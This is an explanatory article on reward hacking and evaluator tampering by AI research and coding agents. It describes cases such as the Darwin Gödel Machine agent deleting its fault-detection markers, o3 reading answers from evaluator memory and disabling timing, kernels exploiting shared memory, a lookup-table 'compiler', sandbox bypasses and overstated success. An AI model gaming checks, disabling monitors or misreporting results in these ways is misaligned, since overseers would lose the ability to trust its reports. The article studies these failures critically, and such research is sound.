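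Replacing the test with an easier one has the effect of tampering with the evaluator, but the system may have done it for convenience. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in one run and logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. That run scored 66% against a ceiling of 70%, so the substitution didn't help.

Two further experiments tested how the systems chose metrics and benchmarks. In the first, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid metrics and corrupted the test labels so that results looked worse on one than on the other. A system that chose metrics to make its results look good should have reported the one with the better score. When the shape-based metric came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the worse score. The AI Scientist often reported both, and in other runs used its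 own measures instead. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

The results on benchmark selection were mixed. Easy benchmarks rose from 18% to 47% of the AI Scientist's choices when it could see the best previous score on each benchmark. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four on the list, which is careless but doesn't favour any particular result.

Other studies report more serious problems, though their figures measure different things. *ScientistOne* (2026) includes an audit of 15 papers from each of five systems. The scores reported by the AI Scientist's second version matched the auditors' in only 5 of the 12 papers checked, and 10 of its 15 papers broke the task's specification, the highest rate of the five. The auditors had built one of the competing systems, which had no such violations, so an independent audit would be useful. They also found a clear case of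 gaming by another system, AI-Researcher, whose program moved values between columns of a table to raise a score for reusing earlier computation, which ruined the table.

Pressure to finish a task seems to make models more likely to hide fabrication. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven language models 33 research tasks in which the only correct response was to admit failure, and found integrity problems in 34.2% of 231 runs. Removing the explicit pressure to complete the task cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models generated synthetic data just as often as before and had mainly become more open about it. The original AI Scientist's invented ablation tables fit this pattern, since its prompt had demanded results that it didn't have. The benchmark's tasks were traps, however, so 34.2% is a poor estimate of how often such problems occur in ordinary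 research.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that about 80% of the cases inspected for the benchmark MLR-Bench contained fabricated or invalid results. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. Neither number alone shows whether the system was pursuing a score or had failed and reported success.

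*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by contrast, found no significant reward hacking in two agent-written projects, based on a reading of all the code and raw model calls. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Seven of the 11 people asked for predictions had expected the agents to cherry-pick or otherwise massage the results. Two projects are too few to establish a rate, but they show that inflated results aren't inevitable in automated research.

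### A reviewer that accepts too much

An automated reviewer could in principle catch inflated results before they reach the archive. The one in the *Nature* article combines five reviews by a language model into a final decision. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of a major machine-learning conference, and describe it as performing comparably to human reviewers. Its balanced accuracy was 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data. The human figure was also 66%, and came from an experiment at another conference in which two committees judged the same papers as each other.

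Balanced accuracy averages the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected, so reviewers with similar scores can make very different errors. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of the papers the conference had accepted. Human committees wrongly accepted 17% and wrongly rejected 52%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of papers differed, but the gap is large. The automated reviewer's leniency is a problem in a system that keeps whatever its reviewer rates highly, because more bad work enters the archive. The GPT-4o reviewer of 2024 wrongly accepted 31% of the rejected papers in an older set.

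The reviewer also sees only the manuscript, where a score from a substituted dataset looks like any other score. To measure how much this matters, Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect the four problems they had studied. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

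This makes one of the *Nature* article's main findings harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues report that the AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models and more computation, but they measure quality by the automated reviewer's score. Better models probably produce better research, but they also write more persuasive papers, and a reviewer that reads only the paper can't easily tell better research from more persuasive writing.

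For a small outside check by human reviewers, the team selected the most promising outputs by hand, checked that the code implemented the ideas, and submitted three papers to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored above the acceptance threshold. The team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

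## How did self-modifying coding agents get past their own checks?

The two best-documented systems got past their checks in different ways. In 2023, a program that rewrote itself produced answers in a shape that its designers' scoring formula mishandled, which gave it an accuracy of over 1000%. In 2025, a coding agent removed the markers that its designers used to detect a fault, and got a perfect score while the fault remained. Unlike The AI Scientist, which had only edited its experiments, these systems edited their own code and built on the edits that scored well.

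### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) began with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because an improver is also code, it can take itself as input.

To do that, it needs a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used what they call the meta-utility, the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of ordinary tasks:

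meta-utility(I) = (1/n) × Σ u(I(u, s))

Here n is the number of tasks, s is the starting solution to a task, u is the function that scores solutions to it, and I(u, s) is the solution that improver I returns. In each round, the current improver rewrites its own code, with the meta-utility as the scoring function:

next improver = I(meta-utility, I)

The language model never changes. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that doing better on ordinary tasks doesn't necessarily make an improver better at improving itself.

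The loop did produce real improvements. In the main task, a program had to predict whether a hidden subset of the bits in a ten-bit string added up to an odd or an even number, given example strings that were sometimes mislabeled. With GPT-4 as the language model, average performance on 50 held-out instances rose over the first three rounds, but it fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One of the GPT-4 improvers also beat the original on five tasks that weren't used to develop it. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

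The reward hacking occurred with an early scoring formula for the main task, which divided the number of predictions that matched the true labels by the number of labels. The formula used NumPy, a Python library for arrays, which often stretches arrays of different shapes to fit each other instead of reporting an error. Suppose there are 100 labels in a row, half 1 and half 0, and a program returns its 100 predictions as a column. NumPy then compares every prediction with every label. Of the 10,000 comparisons, 5,000 match whatever the predictions are, and dividing by 100 gives random guesses and perfect answers the same accuracy of 5,000%.

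Zelikman and colleagues report that the "accuracy" came out at over 1000%, but they don't give the shape that caused the error. The formula ran exactly as they had written it, so this was a weak test rather than tampering. The error was easy to spot because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but in a metric with no upper limit it might have been mistaken for a breakthrough.

Selection also favoured programs that broke limits on how often an improver could call the language model and the scoring function. When these limits weren't strictly enforced, most programs kept to them at first, but those that ignored them performed better, so the loop chose them. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed improvements, 0.42% of GPT-4's attempts and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's appeared to bypass the sandbox that limited what the code could do, and a warning did not lower the rate.

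### How the Darwin Gödel Machine changes itself

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Schmidhuber, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues had their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) test each change on a benchmark instead.

The DGM starts from one deliberately simple agent, made up of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each round, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the chosen parent failed and describes one general improvement for the parent to make.

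On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, the new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. This lets the search recover from changes that lower the score at first. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored lower than their parents.

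An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + offspring)

The score is the fraction of tasks an agent solves, and the offspring count includes only those that can edit code. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. An agent that solves 20% and has no offspring has a weight of about 0.05, so it is still occasionally chosen as a parent. Agents with a perfect score can't become parents.

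This rule and the archive are out of the agents' reach, but the code that writes their own logs is not.

### Were the gains real?

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions of the system. One always chose the best agent as the parent, one had the starting agent make every change, and one kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive. The Polyglot figures in this table come from the 50 tasks used during the search:

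| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot score rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search but by only 16.5 on the full benchmark, nearly a third less, because of ordinary overfitting. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on the remaining ones must have been smaller still. The SWE-bench score comes from a subset of 200 of the 500 tasks and is probably somewhat inflated for the same reason.

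The controls suggest that self-modification helped, but by less than the headline figures might imply. When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The comparison is also uneven because the full run cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Some of the extra cost is probably due to the full system producing more working agents, since only those go on to the longer tests. In the full system, 51.3% of offspring could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in those two controls. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run. On Polyglot, three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

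The transfer tests are the best evidence of real improvement. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. A trick that worked only on SWE-bench could hardly have produced that score. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

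Zhang and colleagues also swapped the language model inside the evolved agents. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The Polyglot agent's advantage over the starting agent nearly vanished with two new models, at 33.3% against 32.0% with one and 36.8% against 35.6% with the other. They count these Polyglot results as evidence that the gains generalise, but differences of about one point are too small to support that.

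The changes look like ordinary engineering. The DGM's agents learned to view part of a file, to replace a single string instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The starting agent's tools were crude, which left plenty of room for such improvements. Making several attempts uses more computation per task, so that part of the gain doesn't come purely from better design.

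Whenever o1 proposed improvements to the SWE-bench agents, it could read the benchmark's private tests and their results, so it could have cheated by suggesting changes that hard-coded the answers. It was told to propose improvements that weren't specific to any repository. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised answers. The transfer to Polyglot supports their finding, because answers to SWE-bench tasks would be useless there.

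### How reliable is SWE-bench Verified?

Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked. The benchmark normally runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that when researchers ran all the developers' tests on solutions from three tools, an average of 7.8% of the solutions that had passed were wrong. If the DGM's solutions failed at the same rate, its score would fall from 50.0% to about 46%, and the starting agent's from 20.0% to about 18%, so most of the gain would remain.

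The benchmark's tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers examined each task, and the review found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Many of the tests required a specific detail, such as a function name, that the task description never mentioned. Such flaws lower the scores of good and bad agents alike, so they shouldn't make an agent appear to improve when it hasn't.

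Memorisation is harder to rule out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so they had seen those tasks in training. OpenAI didn't test the older model that powered the DGM, but Zhang and colleagues thought SWE-bench was probably in the training data of most models. The same unchanged model powered both the starting agent and the best one, so memorisation alone can't explain the rise from 20% to 50%. Better tools might still have helped the model use what it had memorised.

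OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were also broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision that repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. The revised version also grades every solution in a clean container, because agents could get around the earlier set-up. We can therefore learn little from the DGM's absolute score of 50%, and more from comparing agents on the same tasks, particularly when a different benchmark supports the comparison.

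### The tool-use experiment

The best-known case of gaming by the DGM comes from a separate experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to repair a fault in its own agents. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context grew very long and contained all its earlier tool calls and results, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one example, an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, ran no tests but wrote a log showing six tests passing in a total of 0.001 seconds. It then described what each test had verified and explained that such speed was normal because the tests only imitated the database program.

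The designers ran the DGM for 150 rounds to try to reduce these invented tool calls. They gave each agent only three SWE-bench tasks because they thought an agent with this fault would probably show it on any task. An agent could earn up to two points per task. It got up to one point for a log without invented tool calls, and only then could it get up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The second point presumably stopped agents from scoring full marks by giving up on tools. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

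To detect invented calls, the designers inserted markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the model imitated an earlier tool call in plain text, it would probably copy the markers too, so a marker in text the model had written itself indicated an invented call. The designers told the agents not to change the markers. They also hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, because gaming had been more frequent when the functions were visible, though they don't say by how much.

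An agent called node 96 scored 1.67, or five of the six available points, and Zhang and colleagues regard its solution as honest. Its ancestors had first improved the logging so that invented calls were easier to detect. The lineage then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the model's output when no tool had run. This prevents the harm, since the agent no longer reads a false test result, but it also deletes the text that would have revealed the fault. A reader therefore can't distinguish this remedy from concealment by the score alone, and has to look at the code to see that it checks whether a tool ran.

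Node 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. Its last edit removed the lines that wrote the markers. It instead recorded each tool's name, input and result in a new format without them. The model had no markers to copy, so the check would find none even if the model invented tool calls. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the underlying fault remained. They don't explain how the edit also earned the points for using tools. Perhaps a check on every recorded tool call passes automatically when it finds no records.

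Hiding the checking functions didn't prevent this because the agent could edit the code that wrote the markers, which let it disable the check without seeing it. Eurisko's H59 had exploited the same kind of weakness by writing false names into a list that the credit calculation relied on.

It's unclear whether later agents could have inherited node 114's edit. Zhang and colleagues kept most settings from the main experiments, where agents with perfect scores can't become parents. If they treated 2.0 as a perfect score, node 114 had no offspring. An agent that removed only some of the markers and scored 1.67 would have been a likely parent, and its offspring would have inherited the damaged check.

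### The invented log and the missing markers

Popular accounts often combine the invented test log and the removed markers into one story about a system that lied and then covered it up. Sakana AI encouraged this on its web page by giving the invented log as an example of how the DGM "hacked its reward function" and then describing the markers. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, a column in *Fortune*, wrote that the system "lied" about running tests, "forged logs" and then "tried to cheat again".

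The invented log was a model error, and it couldn't have raised the agent's SWE-bench score, because the benchmark runs its own tests on the finished code and doesn't use the agent's log. If anything, the false log probably lowered the score, since an agent is less likely to keep fixing code that its log shows as passing. The designers introduced a reward for test logs only after they had noticed the problem, in the experiment meant to solve it.

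Removing the markers was a lasting change to an agent's code, and it raised the score. This was evaluator tampering, because it made the check report success while the fault was still present. The phrase "cheat again" is wrong about the order of events as well as the motive, since there had been no earlier cheating to repeat. Sakana AI writes that the DGM removed the markers "in some cases", but node 114 is the only case that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail.

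This distinction affects what to expect from better models. A model that handles long contexts more reliably should invent fewer test logs. There is no similar reason to expect fewer edits like node 114's, and a better model might make more of them because it would be better at finding changes that raise the score.

### Did node 114 intend to cheat?

A comment in the published code change gives a harmless reason for the edit, "Use structured format instead of text markers", and the new code does store the information more neatly. Programmers often make changes like this. The checking functions were hidden from the agent, so it couldn't have learned from them that removing the markers would produce a perfect score.

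On the other hand, the agent was told not to change the markers, and the comment shows that it replaced them deliberately. The instruction also hinted that the markers mattered. The DGM's agents improve by using feedback from their evaluation logs, and a capable model might have inferred what the markers were for.

I don't think the comment settles the question in either direction, because a model can write a plausible comment whatever produced the edit.

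Zelikman and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Self-Taught Optimizer. When its programs removed the sandbox, comments in the code gave reasons such as efficiency, and the researchers concluded that a model's "intent" is ill-defined.

An experiment could provide better evidence than the comment of why the agent removed the markers. Researchers could give node 114's parent the same task several hundred times, and in half of the runs tell it that the markers no longer affect any score. If it removed them equally often in both cases, the edit was probably tidying up. If it removed them much more often when they affected the score, the score was influencing the edit, regardless of the comments. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

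Selection needs no intent in any case. If one edit in a hundred happened to break the markers, the chance of at least one such edit in 150 rounds would be:

1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 0.78

Such an edit would get the top score whatever had produced it.

Knowing why an agent removed the markers would help predict what it might do next. An agent that meant to deceive its designers might look for another way around a repaired check, while one that was only tidying its logs would probably leave it alone.

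### An audit of the released runs

Zhang and colleagues found node 114's edit because the archive records every code change. Sakana AI says this record allows such behaviour to be caught quickly. That was true in this case, when a perfect score after two modifications prompted a closer look, but a smaller, less suspicious gain might not have.

The designers also released the model logs from their experiments, which let others look for cases the designers had missed. Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to audit publicly released material from five systems. It reported at least one problem in 63.1% of the DGM's rounds and 73.6% of those of HyperAgents, a later system that can also change its search procedure. The DGM averaged 1.18 reported problems per round. Wang and colleagues also found that the problematic edits often persisted in the ancestry of a system's best agent.

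Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. These figures seem to conflict with that, but the auditors were looking for different things. Their categories include incomplete records, results attributed to the wrong version and measurements that don't support the conclusions drawn from them. An edit can count as tampering without raising any score, so 63.1% isn't the rate at which the DGM gamed its benchmark.

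The auditor also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested it by planting harmful edits in real code changes, along with harmless edits that looked similar. When it had to find the harmful edits itself, it caught 74.9% of them and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. An error rate of 6.3% adds up when a round contains many edits. If a round had ten harmless edits that each carried this risk independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

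1 − 0.937^10 ≈ 0.48

Wang and colleagues designed the planted edits to be confusing. Real edits may be easier to judge, so the true false-alarm rate could be much lower. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted problems, which shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. To learn how many of the DGM's flagged edits resemble node 114's, someone would have to undo each one, rerun the agent and check whether its score fell.

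## How often do coding agents raise the score without the real gain?

Published rates range from under 1% of runs to over 80%, depending on the task and what the researchers counted. Nearly all come from agents that optimise code other than their own. These agents run the same loop as a self-improving system, and researchers can run them thousands of times.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor (GPU). The system took operations written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and translated each one into a working kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programming. It then evolved faster versions from an archive of earlier kernels. The evaluator checked each kernel's output against PyTorch's and timed the kernel.

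Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer made common operations run 10 to 100 times faster than in PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another, but the median over 250 tasks was only 1.34 times.

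Outsiders couldn't reproduce the large speedups. By 24 February, Sakana AI had admitted, in a statement Halfacree quotes, that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator to get some kernels past the correctness check. The company apologised and said it would revise the paper.

The exploit was probably one described in the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark most researchers use for such work. The evaluation code read a kernel's output from the same region of memory as the reference program's output. The correct answer was already there, so a kernel that did nothing could pass, and it would finish in very little time.

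According to Halfacree, Sakana AI had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run. So its researchers knew this kind of gaming occurred and had looked for it, but still published inflated results.

Sakana CEO David Ha told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that the real gain looked closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. The original median of 34% was already in that range, so the exploits may have inflated the most impressive results much more than the typical one.

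A calculation could have exposed the worst cases. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing each kernel with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion a second at the relevant precision:

137 × 10⁹ / (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.00014 seconds

Any kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.14 milliseconds hasn't done the multiplication. This check can't detect a kernel that skips only part of its work and still takes at least that long.

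Sakana AI's researchers later built a harder benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures time in several ways. They also ran a newer version of their optimiser on 200 of the old benchmark's tasks (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speedup was 3.13 times, but fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had shown fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

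The fall in the average doesn't show how common the gaming was. Across 200 tasks, one kernel with a fake 100x speedup raises the arithmetic mean by about 0.5, so three or four such kernels could account for the whole drop.

It is also debatable whether every exploit of a flawed task was gaming. In some of the old tasks the answer was a constant, such as the mean of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to 1. A kernel that returns the constant is mathematically correct, and a good programmer might write the same thing, but it isn't evidence of the agent's skill at writing kernels.

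Harder benchmarks haven't ended the problem. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes a kernel that calculated the correct results during an untimed first pass, left them in the output, and did no work in the timed repeats. The benchmark now clears the chip's cache before every timed run and randomises the inputs in the correctness trials.

### Gains that disappear in real use

Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI tried to measure how often coding agents raise the score without the real gain. Their first study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, is now an appendix to SpecBench. Despite the title, its agents improved GPU kernels and algorithms, not their own code.

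The agents in the study worked on 43 kernel tasks and 10 algorithm tasks, the latter on problems such as scheduling and packing. Each run lasted 100 steps. At every step, the agent proposed edits and saw a public score, and a tree search chose which candidates to develop. A private score, which the agent never saw, measured something closer to the real aim. For kernels, the public score was the kernel's speed by itself, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. For algorithms, the public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set.

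The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one didn't. This happened in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs. Those totals include runs in which the agent reviewed its own work for signs of gaming, an intervention with mixed results. Without it, the rates for the three models were:

| Model | GPU kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
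| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 43.3% ± 19.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1 | 55.7% ± 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 33.3% ± 13.1 |

The order of the models reverses between the two columns. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on kernels and the lowest on algorithms, so neither column reliably indicates a model's general tendency to game. The algorithm figures are also imprecise because they come from only ten problems.

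The word "hacking" is too strong for much of what the study counted. A kernel can be faster by itself and make no measurable difference to training, simply because training spends little time on that operation. If an operation takes up a share *p* of the total time and a new kernel makes it *s* times faster, the whole workload speeds up by:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If an operation takes 2% of training time, a kernel that runs it 1.5 times faster speeds up training by about 0.7%. Timing noise could hide a gain that small, and a little extra time spent converting data between formats could cancel it. The study would then label a legitimate and fairly good kernel as a hack.

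A private evaluation that failed to run also counted as hacking. Some of these failures probably came from kernels that cheated by leaving out work that training needs, such as calculating gradients. Others may have come from ordinary incompatibility, and the study doesn't separate the two. On the algorithm tasks, Zhao and colleagues equate hacking with overfitting to the public test cases, which doesn't require an exploit.

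On the kernel tasks, the paper's measure of hacking rose with longer searches, from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The paper calls this figure both the hacking rate and the difference between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a real gain. The second description fits better, because the final hacking rate was higher than 57.8%. The difference can be smaller than the hacking rate because a task that improves only on the private score narrows the difference without reducing the number of hacks.

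We would expect part of the rise even from agents that don't try to game the test. The search keeps the best public score it has seen, so the number of tasks with a public gain cannot fall, whereas the private score can. The early steps may also find most of the real improvements, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, leaving later steps little to find except changes that help only on the public test.

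About three in four of the study's kernels that were faster in isolation did not make training faster. Why this happened matters for designing the agent, but much less for deciding whether to believe the score.

### SpecBench and longer programs

SpecBench applies the same idea to whole programs, and its private tests are fairer because they only combine features that the written specification covers. The 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues ran Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode on these tasks about 2,000 times in total.

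Every model could reach a near-perfect score on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points higher on the visible tests than on the held-out ones with all three search methods. For the other two agents, the gap depended on the search method. Codex's was largest when the search kept only the best version so far, and OpenCode's was largest with tree search.

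The gap also grew with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of ways features can interact, which rises much faster than the number of features. Writing separate code for each feature, which caused the database failure described earlier, is therefore a bigger problem in larger programs.

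More search didn't close the gap, and the worst gaps often widened in later steps. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on an SQL database from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler, where the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of conflicting requirements. On several other tasks, the added tests made hardly any difference.

Codex produced the 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed for a compiler in one of these runs. It had run the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved the outputs. When given a program, the "compiler" looked it up in the table and produced code that printed the saved result. Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the failures they inspected came from features that didn't work together or edge cases the agent had missed.

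A case study in SpecBench shows how large the gap between visible and held-out test scores can get without any gaming of the visible tests. It evaluated a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision with a different set of tests. The compiler scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected. The tests used to build it had contained only valid programs.

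Zhao and colleagues treat this as reward hacking too, but nobody had optimised the compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, so it can't have gamed them. More probably, a blind spot in testing can produce a gap of roughly 15 points on this task. The median gap for autonomous agents on the same task was 55 points, which leaves about 40 points for other causes.

### Exploits found by reading transcripts

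Researchers can count exploits more directly by reading what the agents did. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports on an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model gamed the score in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times higher, which implies at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed the score at some point in every run.

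RE-Bench let the model see the whole scoring function, which may explain much of the difference, though its tasks were also harder and used different harnesses. On one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel. Its program instead searched the running evaluator's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the function that made the timing accurate. This is gaming under any definition, unlike a kernel that merely fails to speed up training.

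The method makes errors, mostly by missing cases. On RE-Bench, reviewers looked for suspiciously high scores and read all the runs on the tasks where they had found gaming. On HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, a language model flagged suspicious runs for people to check. METR compared the two approaches on runs by an older model. Both caught the same two cases, the language model alone caught two more, and the search for high scores alone caught one more.

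Those numbers allow a rough estimate of what both methods missed. One method found four cases, the other found three, and they had two in common. If they miss cases independently, the total is about:

4 × 3 / 2 = 6

The two methods found five cases between them, so they probably missed about one. That estimate rests on very few cases and is probably too low, because a subtle exploit is likely to escape both methods. Some cases are also hard to classify. On one task, o3 often tried to read answers from the machine, and METR counted these attempts as gaming even though no answers were there.

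METR also tested whether instructions reduced gaming. On one task, o3 planned to game the score in 80% of 20 runs. The rate stayed at 80% when METR asked it not to cheat, and was 95% when METR asked it to use only the methods the designer intended. With 20 runs per instruction, the increase to 95% could easily be chance, but neither request had an obvious benefit. Separately, METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

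Later figures vary even more. The first, second and last rows of this table come from the survey by Rogero, who took them from METR, the coding-tool company Cursor and the research organisation Transluce. The others come from *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model and setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
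|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early tasks from the MirrorCode benchmark | Attempts to game the score | About 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | Finding a known solution instead of working one out | 63% of successes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding problems | Gaming the tests | 45.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | Gaming the tests | 37.5% |
| Real coding sessions with users | Severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight | Nearly 2% of sessions |

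These rates depend heavily on how much opportunity and incentive the setting gives an agent to game the test. An agent can pass an impossible problem only by gaming the test, so such problems are a good measure of what a model does when it can't succeed honestly. They are a poor estimate of how often models game tests in ordinary work. The 63% is a share of successes, not of all attempts, and it relies on a language model's judgement of the runs.

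Instructions seem to have more effect on some newer models. When the prompt discouraged gaming, Mythos Preview's gaming rate on the impossible problems fell from 37.5% to 20.0%, and Opus 4.6's fell from 45.0% to 37.5%. But on impossible tasks that involved using a graphical interface, the same kind of prompt raised Opus 4.6's rate from 24.0% to 31.6%.

Gaming has also begun to make some capability scores unusable. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, though it didn't publish the rate. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it excluded those runs, with a confidence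 interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement.

A falling rate would be hard to interpret too. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. In a note added six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that observing no failures in its tests does not establish reliability.

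### Do stronger models game the score less?

SpecBench suggests that more capable models game less. The gap it measured shrank as models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went up, though even the strongest models still had one. But according to Rogero, Cursor found that more capable models generally gamed more, except among GPT models, and the benchmark ImpossibleBench found the same, except among Claude models.

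The studies may disagree mostly because they measure different things. The gap in SpecBench comes largely from programs whose parts don't work together, and a model that programs better makes fewer of those mistakes. Other studies count exploits, which take skill. For example, o3 searched the evaluator's memory for the answer, which a weak model could hardly have done.

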